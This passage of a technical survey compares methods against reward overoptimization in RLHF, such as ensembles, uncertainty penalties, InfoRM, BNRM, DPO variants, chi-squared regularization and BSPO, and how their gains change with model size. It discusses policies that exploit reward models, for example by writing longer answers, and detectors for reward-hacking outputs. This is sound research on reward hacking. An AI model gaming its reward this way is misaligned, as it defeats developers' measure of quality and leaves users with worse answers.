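Google DeepMind, where WARM originated, has also used the method in released models. Its report on Gemma 3, a family of open models from 1B to 27B, lists an improved version of WARM among its reinforcement learning techniques and says that training included weight-averaged reward models built from human feedback. This is evidence that the method is practical at that scale. Google DeepMind may have used it even for a small gain, since an averaged reward model takes no more compute to run than a single one.

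The report credits its new post-training recipe with large improvements, and describes the 4B Gemma 3 model as competitive with the 27B Gemma 2 model. Besides WARM, the recipe included distillation from a larger model, rewards from running code, and rewards for correct answers to math problems. The report's ablations focus on architecture and vision, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from WARM. To measure that, Google DeepMind would need to train the same policies against a single unaveraged reward model. Repeating the comparison with reward models of several sizes would show how the gain changes with scale.

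## Uncertainty penalties and reward model regularizers across model sizes

Weight averaging leaves a single reward model, so there is no disagreement between models to penalize. Several other methods can still estimate from one network how far to trust its reward. Regularizers change how the reward model trains so that it relies less on features a policy can exploit. Most of these methods need little more compute than an ordinary reward model, so they are practical for large models. But few of the experiments vary model size within one model family.

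### Distance from the training data

A reward model's scoring layer multiplies the last-layer embedding e(x, y), a list of d numbers, by a weight vector φ. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that pretraining gives the network embeddings that work across many kinds of text, whereas φ depends entirely on the preference data. The reward should then be least reliable for answers whose embeddings are unlike those in the data. They measure this with

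$$U(x,y)=b\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top}M^{-1}e(x,y)},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{y\in\{y_i^+,\,y_i^-\}}e(x_i,y)\,e(x_i,y)^{\top}$$

The sum covers both answers in each of the N training comparisons, λ is a constant that makes M invertible, and b sets the scale. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the reward error is with high probability at most U plus a constant.

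Suppose embeddings have two components and M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The second entry is small because the training answers rarely used the second component. With b = 1, an answer with embedding (2, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one with embedding (0, 2) has an uncertainty of 2.

A penalty on U can therefore penalize a policy for moving in directions the training answers rarely covered, but it misses errors in well-covered directions. If the data include many long answers, U stays low for long answers even when biased labels have caused the scoring layer to overrate them, because M contains no labels. M also counts each answer separately, although the reward model learns only from the difference between the two answers in a pair. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, U can be low for formal answers even though the comparisons contain no evidence about whether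 people like formality.

The formula also gives a reason to retune the penalty at each size. Averaged over the 2N training answers, the quantity under the square root is

$$\frac{1}{2N}\big(d-\lambda\operatorname{tr}M^{-1}\big)\;\le\;\frac{d}{2N}$$

Larger models usually have longer embeddings. If d doubles and the data stay the same, U on familiar answers can rise by a factor of up to about 1.4 for the same b, so a penalty tuned on a small reward model could be too strong for a large one. The penalty still takes little compute. For Pythia 1B, d is 2,048, so the inverse of M has 4.2 million entries, and a developer can compute it once before training.

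Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, doesn't subtract U from each answer's reward. It chooses a single worst-case φ, within a confidence region around the trained one, for all answers together. Its formula implies a total deduction of

$$b\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}$$

where g is the average embedding of the policy's answers minus the average embedding of a set of acceptable reference answers. In the two-component example, answers at (0, 2) and (0, −2) each have an uncertainty of 2, but their average is (0, 0). If the reference answers also average to zero, AdvPO deducts nothing. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing answers one by one, and report that it led to better policies in human-assisted evaluation. The same leniency lets through unusual bad answers whose embeddings cancel out.

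### LoRA ensembles and Bayesian scoring layers

Zhai and colleagues (2023) make each member of the ensemble smaller by having all members share one frozen network and differ only in their LoRA adapters. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million. An extra term in training encourages the adapters to differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues object that reinforcement learning still requires querying every adapter for every answer, which can slow it down considerably.

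Disagreement among adapters can reveal answers whose scores the comparisons don't settle. But an adapter ensemble can't detect a mistake in the frozen features if every adapter inherits it. The term that pushes adapters apart might also increase disagreement on both good and bad answers.

Using larger reward models in an ensemble doesn't necessarily help either. When Ono and colleagues enlarged the three full reward models in their variance-penalized ensemble from 410M to 1B parameters, the Pythia 1B policy's win rate on TL;DR barely changed, from 6.1% to 5.9%.

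A Bayesian reward model replaces the single weight vector with a probability distribution over weight vectors. In an appendix, Ono and colleagues derive a simple version, the Laplace approximation, for the scoring layer alone. It is a normal distribution centered on the trained weights w, with covariance H⁻¹, where

$$H=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(m_i)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\,u_iu_i^{\top}$$

Here uᵢ is the embedding of the preferred answer minus the embedding of the rejected one, and mᵢ = w·uᵢ is the gap between their rewards. Because H uses these differences, it handles the formality example correctly. Both answers are equally formal, so uᵢ is zero in that direction and the weight on formality stays as uncertain as it was before training. Pairs with similar rewards get the most weight in H, since σ(mᵢ)(1 − σ(mᵢ)) is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and about 0.05 when they differ by three.

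This model still can't be used to detect systematically wrong labels. Flipping every label while keeping the embeddings fixed would change the sign of each uᵢ and of the trained w, but it would leave the gaps mᵢ and H unchanged. A reward model that had learned exactly the wrong preferences would therefore be as confident as one that had learned the right ones.

Ono and colleagues also show that averaging over the distribution gives the ordinary policy update. This kind of Bayesian scoring layer therefore changes training only if the developer uses the distribution's spread, for example in a penalty.

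### How easily an answer's advantage changes sign

Ono and colleagues' own method, SignCert-PO, discounts answers that a small change to the scoring layer would move to the other side of the average reward for the same prompt. Write Aⱼ for an answer's advantage, which is its reward minus that average. The smallest change to the scoring weights that would reverse its sign is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

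where hⱼ is the answer's embedding and h̄ is the group's average embedding. SignCert-PO multiplies Aⱼ by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, which amounts to moving it by ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖ toward zero and possibly past it. If ε is 0.5 and the embedding lies 2 units from the average, an advantage of 2 becomes 1. An advantage of 0.4 becomes −0.6, so training discourages an answer it would otherwise have encouraged.

Embedding distance contributes less than you might expect from the formula. When Ono and colleagues weighted answers by the size of the advantage alone, the Pythia 1B policy won 54.3% of comparisons on TL;DR, against 60.0% with the full method and 21.0% without mitigation. Discounting answers with rewards close to the group average therefore accounted for about 33 points of the 39-point gain. An answer that exploits the reward model can keep most of its influence if its reward is far higher than those of the other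 answers.

### InfoRM

The methods above take the reward model as given and try to limit the damage from its errors. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to prevent the errors by adding an information bottleneck, a compressed representation S between the network and the score. Write X for the text and Y for the human ranking. The objective is

$$\max\; I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y)$$

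where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reveals about another. The first term favors representations that predict the ranking. The second charges for information about the text that the ranking doesn't account for, and β sets the price.

Neither quantity is practical to compute for long texts, so InfoRM maximizes an approximation. For each text, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every component of S. The method draws a random sample s from that distribution, and a small network g turns s into a reward. For one comparison, training maximizes

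$$\log\sigma\big(g(s^+)-g(s^-)\big)-\beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S\mid x^+)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S\mid x^-)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

A component with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every text costs nothing and carries no information. A component with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 costs

$$\tfrac12\big(2^2+0.5^2-1-\log 0.5^2\big)\approx 2.3\text{ nats}$$

The objective favors keeping a feature only if it improves the prediction of rankings by more than β times the information it adds to the representation. The bottleneck should therefore remove features that have little to do with the labels. But if labelers consistently prefer long answers, length predicts the labels Y, so the objective favors keeping it.

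Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM in a simulation based on Coste and colleagues' design. They trained a 1.4B Pythia policy with PPO against proxies built from Pythia models of 70M, 410M and 1.4B, and measured the results with a 7B gold model. With standard 1.4B reward models, the gold score fell late in training while the proxy score rose. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, whether the labels were clean or 25% were flipped.

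They also report results with a 7B reward model and describe the method as effective at all four sizes, but it could still help less at the larger ones. The 7B result can't extend a trend from the simulation, where the largest proxy was 1.4B, because the tests outside the simulation had no gold model to supply a comparable score.

InfoRM can also serve as a detector. Miao and colleagues found that an overoptimized policy's answers appear as outliers in S, and they propose using this to decide when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures how far each answer lies from the starting policy's answers with the Mahalanobis distance,

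$$\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's answers in that space. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much farther out than normal ones.

This formula closely resembles Zhang and colleagues' U, but the two groups report different results for ordinary reward models. Miao and colleagues saw no such outliers without the bottleneck, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that ordinary last-layer embeddings signal overoptimization. The groups used different measures, so both findings could be right. Developers should check the signal on their own reward model before relying on it.

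### A better pretrained model of the same size

Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed hidden-state regularization under the name GRM. It keeps the word-predicting layer that is normally removed from a reward model and trains it alongside the scoring layer. This is meant to preserve the general features learned in pretraining, so that the reward model scores unfamiliar answers more accurately.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) changes the form of the reward instead. Its method, BNRM, computes the reward as θ·Φ, where θ lists how strongly an answer activates each of a set of factors and Φ gives each factor a weight shared by all answers. BNRM treats both as non-negative random variables and pushes most of their entries toward zero. When a factor's shared weight is near zero, a policy gains almost no reward by activating it.

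Duan and colleagues compared these regularizers and InfoRM with a standard reward model. They used two of Google's language models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B, which have similar parameter counts. The standard reward model's accuracy on RewardBench is 64.5% with Gemma 2B and 75.7% with Gemma 2 2B. The table shows each regularizer's gain in accuracy, in percentage points, after training on 40,000 comparisons, calculated from the published accuracies. Each cell gives Gemma 2B first and Gemma 2 2B second.

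| Test | GRM | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (same source as the training data) | 2.7 → 1.3 | 2.8 → −0.6 | 5.4 → 2.7 |
| HHH Alignment | 8.4 → 1.3 | 13.6 → −0.3 | 13.3 → 3.6 |
| MT-Bench | 3.9 → 0.9 | 2.3 → 1.3 | 6.1 → 3.5 |
| RewardBench | 2.3 → 1.6 | 6.7 → 3.5 | 8.0 → 4.0 |

All twelve gains are smaller with the newer model. With 400,000 comparisons, ten of the twelve gains are smaller with it. BNRM also removed a smaller share of the errors on RewardBench, 16% instead of 23%, so the gains didn't shrink only because there were fewer errors left. Since the parameter count barely changed, these regularizers seem to help less when the reward model is better for reasons other than size.

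The pattern holds only partly with noisy labels. When Duan and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, BNRM's gain on RewardBench rose from 6.5 points with Gemma 2B to 13.1 with Gemma 2 2B, but its gains on the other three tests still shrank. They also trained BNRM at five times the baselines' learning rate, which may explain part of its lead.

These figures measure accuracy on fixed answers. Best-of-n sampling with up to 405 samples, or 5 nats, tests overoptimization more directly. With Gemma 2 2B, the answers BNRM selected received higher gold scores than those the standard reward model selected.

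BNRM also reduced the reward model's preference for long answers, which an ensemble can't do when all its members share that preference. On a test where the worse answers are longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12 with Gemma 2B. But accuracy on that test rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so BNRM still ranked the worse answer higher in most pairs.

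At 8B, Duan and colleagues applied BNRM to an existing reward model that was already among the best on RewardBench, and its score rose from 93.1% to 93.6%. The base model, training data and starting point all differed from the 2B experiments, so the small gain isn't evidence about the effect of model size. They then used this reward model to train 8B policies. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred one of these policies 51% of the time and the model it was trained from 31% of the time. This shows that training improved the policy, but it doesn't measure BNRM's gain over a standard reward model.

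### A reward model that follows the policy

GRM, InfoRM and BNRM all finish training the reward model before reinforcement learning starts, but R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, keeps adjusting it during reinforcement learning. R2M feeds the policy's last-layer hidden states into a small module that combines them with the reward model's embedding. After each policy update, it retrains only this module and the reward model's scoring layer. The combined embedding starts with zero weight, which increases during training.

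R2M updates its reward model without collecting new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the answer with the highest reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. If the policy has found an exploit, the exploit may be the highest-scoring answer, and the update would strengthen the mistake. R2M can adapt to changes in what the policy writes, but it has no outside evidence that a reward is wrong. In the published runs, the updates still helped on average, raising the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another.

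Those two policies, a 3B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model, trained against the same 8B reward model. Under one reinforcement learning algorithm, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.7% to 25.8% with the 3B policy and from 29.5% to 35.6% with the 8B policy. It also limited the common exploit of writing longer answers, which grew by 6% for the 8B policy with R2M, compared with 17% under ordinary training.

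The gain roughly doubles with the larger policy, but the model family also changes. The 8B policy and the reward model are both Llama models, which might make the policy's hidden states easier for the reward model to use.

### Which experiments bear on size

The table lists what each experiment varied. The experiments used different judges and measures, so the rows show the direction of each effect, but its size can't be compared across rows. The AdvPO row reports Ono and colleagues' test of that method.

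| Method | Reward model sizes | Policy sizes | Measure of gain | Direction with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 70M, 410M, 1.4B | 1.4B | Final gold reward | Described as effective at each size; shrinkage not established |
| GRM | 2B | None | Accuracy | Silent: one size |
| BNRM | 2B, 8B | 8B | Accuracy | Silent: base model and data change |
| R2M | 8B | 3B, 8B | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Silent: model family changes |
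| AdvPO, Pythia | 1B, 2.8B | 1B, 2.8B | Final win rate on TL;DR | Shrinks, but both models and the judge change |
| SignCert-PO, Pythia | 1B, 2.8B | 1B, 2.8B | Final win rate on TL;DR | Shrinks, but both models grow |
| SignCert-PO, Pythia | 1B | 1B, 6.9B | Final win rate on TL;DR | Shrinks, but the source of the labels changes |

The most informative evidence comes from SignCert-PO. GPT-4.1 Nano judged only the larger policies in the main results, but Ono and colleagues also used it to rescore the Pythia 1B policies, so the same judge scored policies of three sizes. A separate experiment paired a 6.9B policy with a 1B reward model.

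| Policy and reward model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | SignCert-PO | Gain in points | Share of gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B and 1B | 28.6% | 78.5% | 49.9 | 70% |
| 2.8B and 2.8B | 63.6% | 72.0% | 8.4 | 23% |
| 6.9B and 1B | 87.3% | 89.0% | 1.7 | 13% |

The gain shrinks by either measure, so the change of judge doesn't explain the decline. Ono and colleagues' explanation is that small reward models lose accuracy faster and need more mitigation. This fits the first two rows but is harder to apply to the third, where the reward model was as small as in the first and the policy still reached 87.3% without mitigation.

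The larger policy may have moved less from its starting point, as Gao and colleagues found when comparing policies after the same number of steps. The 1B reward models may also have differed in quality, since their labels came from GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger policies and from an 8B reward model for the smallest. The 6.9B result comes from a single seed, so its 1.7-point gain could be noise.

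The gain depends even more on when training stops. Under the original 8B judge, SignCert-PO beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 39.0 points at the end of training with Pythia 1B. When each run stopped at its best checkpoint, the win rates were 62.1% and 55.8%, a gain of 6.3 points. Most of the final gain at 1B therefore came from preventing a late collapse. The steep decline in the final gain with size may mean that the larger runs collapsed less, and it doesn't show that the gain at the best checkpoints shrank.

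Two further experiments changed the quality of the reward model while keeping its size at 1B. In the first, Ono and colleagues gave it more preference data and used the best SignCert-PO threshold for each amount. The gain was 39 points with about 116,000 comparisons, 5 with five times that number, 23 with ten times, and −8 with twenty times, by which point the reward model had overfitted. Most of these results come from single runs, so the individual values are unreliable.

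In the second, they retrained the reward model during the run on the policy's latest answers. This alone raised the win rate under ordinary reinforcement learning from 21.0% to 57.6%, and adding SignCert-PO raised it only to 62.3%. Fresh training data therefore removed most of SignCert-PO's gain with no change in model size. A larger reward model could also shrink that gain by being more accurate on the policy's answers.

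## Regularizers on the policy across model sizes

A developer can limit how the policy moves away from its starting point without changing the reward. The KL penalty is the standard way to do this. Newer regularizers penalize large changes in probability more heavily, or steer the policy toward answers like those in the preference data.

### Whether the KL penalty does more than stop training early

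Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in runs where the policy and the reward model both had 1.2B parameters. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. At a given KL distance from the initial policy, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

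If the penalty only stops training early, its tuned gain is zero, but its fixed-setting gain can still be large with a weak reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score on the earlier reinforcement learning curve, d(α − β log d), peaks at 1.36 after about 7 nats and falls to 0.62 by 36 nats. A penalty that holds the policy at the peak therefore gains 0.73 over a run that continues to 36 nats. If a larger reward model halves β, the score reaches 3.31 at 36 nats and is still rising, so the penalty can only lower it.

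Gao and colleagues' runs without an explicit KL penalty still had some regularization, because PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

Later evidence from a 7B policy is compatible with theirs. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried several penalty coefficients and found that the gold score rose consistently only while the policy stayed near its starting point. But they ran this comparison to promote a competing method, and it doesn't directly test whether the penalty is equivalent to early stopping. Miao and colleagues' comparison with ensembles at 8B showed that the KL penalty remains a competitive baseline at this scale.

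### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods build the KL penalty into a single training objective. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the earlier formula for the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

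where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Z(x) cancels from the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which is

$$m=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

DPO trains the policy to minimize −log σ(m) over the preference data, so the policy also serves as a reward model, with an implicit reward of λ log(π/π₀).

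The coefficient λ sets how far the policy must move to fit a preference. The predicted chance that the preferred answer wins reaches 95% when m is about 3, which requires the odds of that answer against the rejected one to rise by a factor of e^{3/λ}. This factor is about 400 when λ is 0.5 and about ten trillion when λ is 0.1.

DPO can overoptimize even though it never samples new answers during training. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a small example. Suppose there are three possible answers, a, b and c, with starting probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has probability zero, no matter how the policy divides the rest between a and c. Training can therefore end with c at 50%, even if c is the worst answer.

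### Direct alignment from 1B to 6.9B

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on 92,000 comparisons between Reddit summaries. They compared DPO with two relatives that use the same m but a different loss:

- IPO minimizes (m − 1)², so it pulls m back if it rises above 1.
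- SLiC minimizes max(0, 1 − m), so it stops pushing once m reaches 1 but doesn't pull it back.

They ran each method at each size with seven values of λ. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. With that many posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between individual runs mean little.

Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL distance increased. The 6.9B runs with weak KL constraints usually did best after training on a quarter of the data, then declined as their KL distance kept growing. DPO and SLiC showed a similar pattern with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

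At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models did and began to overoptimize almost immediately. Both larger models reached much higher win rates, and the 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization.

These results can't separate the effects of policy size and reward model size, because one network serves as both. In Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments, a larger proxy reward model slowed the decline, while a larger policy barely moved the peak, which suggests that the improvement comes mainly from reward model size. But direct alignment could behave differently, because it never uses a separate reward model to score new answers.

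IPO generally kept the policy closer to its starting point than DPO or SLiC did at the same λ. The 1B model still overoptimized with IPO, while the 6.9B model, the largest of the three, showed little or no overoptimization. This is some evidence about how a regularizer's benefit scales with model size, but it doesn't establish that IPO's gain after tuning grew.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well when win rate replaced the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d (the square root of KL distance), the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate as d increases, but don't show which of the two curves is right.

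### Length and other simple features

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much answer length alone explained the variation in the implicit reward. Length explained much more for the 1B model than for the two larger ones. At every size, it explained more when the policy had stayed closer to its starting point. They hypothesize that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to its starting point.

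If so, a remedy aimed at length should help small models most. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the DPO objective for the 2.8B model. It improved length-adjusted win rates but didn't remove overoptimization, and may have made it worse. At some strengths of the KL constraint, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one, so the policy must have been exploiting other features too. They tested the correction only at that size, so we don't know how its benefit changes with model size.

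The usual training statistics were not enough to pick out the best policy. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference data was not clearly related to win rate. With IPO, the two seemed weakly related across all sizes, but only because larger models both predicted preferences better and wrote better summaries.

### Chi-squared regularization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. Its alternative, based on the chi-squared divergence, penalizes the probability ratio itself. If training makes an answer 100 times more likely, the ratio is 100 but its logarithm is only 4.6.

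The ratio matters because it limits how far errors in a reward model can grow when the policy changes. Write e for the reward model's error on an answer. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}|e|\right]\le\sqrt{C(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]},\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]$$

The coverage coefficient C(π) is low when the starting policy often produces the answers that π often gives. If π always gives an answer that the starting policy gave 1% of the time, C is 100 and the KL distance is 4.6 nats. The error can then be ten times as large as on the starting policy's answers. If the starting policy gave that answer 0.01% of the time, the KL distance only doubles, but the error can be 100 times as large as on the starting policy's answers.

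Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) to combine both penalties. It also clips extreme values of m. They illustrate the difference with four possible answers, a₀ to a₃. The starting policy gives a₀ half the time and a₁ and a₂ 1/(2n) of the time each, where n is the number of comparisons. The true reward is 0.5 for a₀, 1 for a₁ and 0 for the others. Since a₁ and a₂ may never appear in the data, the learned reward can have their values swapped, so that a₂ scores highest.

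With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.05, the formulas imply that the optimal policy outputs the worthless a₂ 96% of the time under the KL penalty and 0.5% of the time under the combined penalty. The average true reward is 0.02 with the KL penalty and 0.50 with the combined one. But raising λ to about 0.15 increases the KL-penalized policy's average to 0.47. Tuning λ therefore removes most of the combined penalty's advantage at this sample size, even in an example built to show the KL penalty's weakness. Huang and colleagues show that the difference remaining after tuning matters more as n grows, because DPO's shortfall shrinks far more slowly.

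The experiment used a 1B Pythia policy on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates at the end of training, averaged over three seeds.

| λ and training length | DPO | χPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 1 epoch | 55.8% | 56.5% | 0.7 |
| 0.05, 2 epochs | 50.3% | 56.1% | 5.8 |
| 0.05, 4 epochs | 38.0% | 48.0% | 10.0 |
| 0.005, 1 epoch | 14.7% | 50.6% | 35.9 |
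| 0.005, 2 epochs | 3.4% | 52.8% | 49.4 |
| 0.005, 4 epochs | 0.5% | 51.6% | 51.1 |

χPO's gain over DPO is very large at settings where DPO collapses. When each method uses its best setting from the table, the gain is 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. χPO also kept the policy closer to its starting point at the same λ, so the same λ regularizes the two methods by different amounts. χPO clearly reduces the harm from a bad setting, which is valuable when compute for tuning is limited. If larger models collapse less under plain DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues' results suggest, the gain at a fixed setting should shrink with size, but an experiment at 1B alone can't test this.

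### An added supervised loss

Liu and colleagues address the problem in their three-answer example by adding a second term to DPO. Their method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big]-\eta\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\big]$$

The second term, weighted by η, is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the preferred answers. In the example, it pushes all the probability toward a, so c no longer gains probability.

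They derive RPO from the problem of finding the policy that does best under the least favorable reward model that still fits the data reasonably well. If the n comparisons cover a target policy, the trained policy's shortfall against it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The derivation assumes that the set of possible reward models has a property close to convexity, which roughly means that blending two of them gives another one in the set. Huang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for language models, and prove that without it the combined loss can fail to protect against overoptimization. The proof behind RPO may therefore not apply to language models, though RPO may still work in practice.

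Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models of about 7B parameters, each trained on different preference data. GPT-4 judged all three tests.

| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| RPO's win rate against DPO, 150 held-out prompts | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10, DPO → RPO | 7.28 → 7.38 | 7.69 → 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate, DPO → RPO | 21.2% → 23.3% | 15.4% → 15.5% |

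RPO did better in every row, but by small margins. With 150 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 points, so neither win rate is clearly above 50%. Liu and colleagues chose η on held-out data but kept DPO's original λ for both methods, so the table doesn't show the gain over a fully tuned DPO. The AlpacaEval gain is 2.1 points for one model and 0.2 for the other, although the models are about the same size. In a comparison across model families, differences in the base model and data could easily hide an effect of size.

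They also report that preferred answers stay more probable under RPO than under DPO, and they interpret this as less overoptimization. But RPO's supervised term directly raises those probabilities, so this is weak evidence of better quality. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved at first as the probability of preferred answers fell, and declined only after it had fallen further, so some decline in that probability may be necessary for improvement.

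### Staying within the reward model's training data

Dai and colleagues propose behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which restricts the policy to text similar to the answers the reward model was trained on. As in GRM, the reward model keeps its word-predicting layer and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in those answers. A token is "supported" if the training answers could plausibly have contained it at that point. In the theory, this means its probability is above zero, but a real network gives every token some probability, so an implementation needs a cutoff.

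During reinforcement learning, PPO trains another network to estimate the future reward from each point in an answer. BSPO changes the target for that estimate to

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{the usual estimate} & \text{if token } a \text{ is supported after text } s\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where Q_min is the lowest possible value. The policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens, while rewards for fully supported answers stay the same. A KL penalty, by contrast, charges for any move away from the starting policy, including moves toward answers that the reward model can judge well.

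Dai and colleagues checked whether support predicts reliability by comparing the policy's answers with the starting model's. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the answers were fully supported and on 58.1% when they weren't. Dai and colleagues also prove that, with exact estimates, BSPO keeps improving the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. The proof doesn't cover the proxy's errors on supported text, such as a learned preference for long answers.

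The main BSPO experiment trained a 7B policy against proxies of 774M, 1.1B and 2.7B parameters, with an 8B gold model. BSPO's gold score kept rising with all three proxies and ended higher than the scores for plain PPO, a KL penalty and two conservative ensembles of four reward models each. The proxies come from three different model families, so the experiment shows that BSPO works with varied reward models but doesn't isolate the effect of size.

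In Ono and colleagues' less favorable comparison, BSPO's gains with smaller models turned into losses in two of three tests with larger ones. The judge also changed, so size may not be the cause. If it is, a plausible reason is that a larger reward model may judge unfamiliar text more accurately, so a rule that excludes such text would block more good answers. Dai and colleagues prove that BSPO finds the best supported policy, but ordinary reinforcement learning with a good reward model may find a better one outside that set.

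### Reward shaping

Reward shaping transforms the reward model's score before the policy trains on it. One option is to subtract the score of a reference answer and apply the sigmoid function, which gives σ(r − r_ref). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a person prefers the new answer to the reference. Raising r − r_ref from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the shaped reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. Training then does little to push the policy toward extreme scores, where the reward model is probably least reliable.

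The transformation never changes which of two answers to a prompt scores higher, so it can't correct a reward model that ranks a bad answer first. Its effect also depends on the scale of the scores. If a larger reward model separates answers by wider margins, more answers will fall on the flat part of the curve, and a developer may need to rescale the scores for each reward model size.

Dai and colleagues tested a related method, constrained PPO, which holds the proxy score below a threshold where earlier runs began to overoptimize. The proxy score stayed near the threshold as intended, but the gold score kept changing. Limiting the proxy score therefore doesn't keep answer quality constant, since a policy can replace good answers with bad ones that get the same proxy score.

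### Data coverage and parameter count

The guarantees for these regularizers depend mainly on how well the data cover good answers. For χPO, with λ chosen to suit a target policy π*, the shortfall in true reward is, up to a constant, at most

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

R is the maximum reward, V limits the gaps between implicit rewards, |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Only the target policy's coverage affects the bound, whereas DPO's performance can depend on the worst-covered policy the network can represent. The result requires preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer an equivalent guarantee for preferences in general.

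Parameter count enters this formula only through |Π|, and a higher count weakens the guarantee. A network with 1 billion 16-bit parameters can represent at most 2^{16 billion} policies, so log |Π| could be as high as 11 billion. With 92,000 comparisons, the square root is then at least 350, far too large for the bound to be informative. Doubling the parameters would raise it by 41%. A finer measure of the network's complexity would give a smaller number, but the formula still couldn't predict a gain of a few points in win rate.

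Policy size could also affect the gains through coverage. If a larger starting policy gives a good answer 10% of the time instead of 1%, C(π*) for a policy that always gives that answer falls from 100 to 10, and the bound falls by a factor of about three. This benefit requires new comparisons between answers sampled from the larger policy. Those comparisons would also improve plain DPO, so the regularizer's advantage over it could shrink even as both policies improve.
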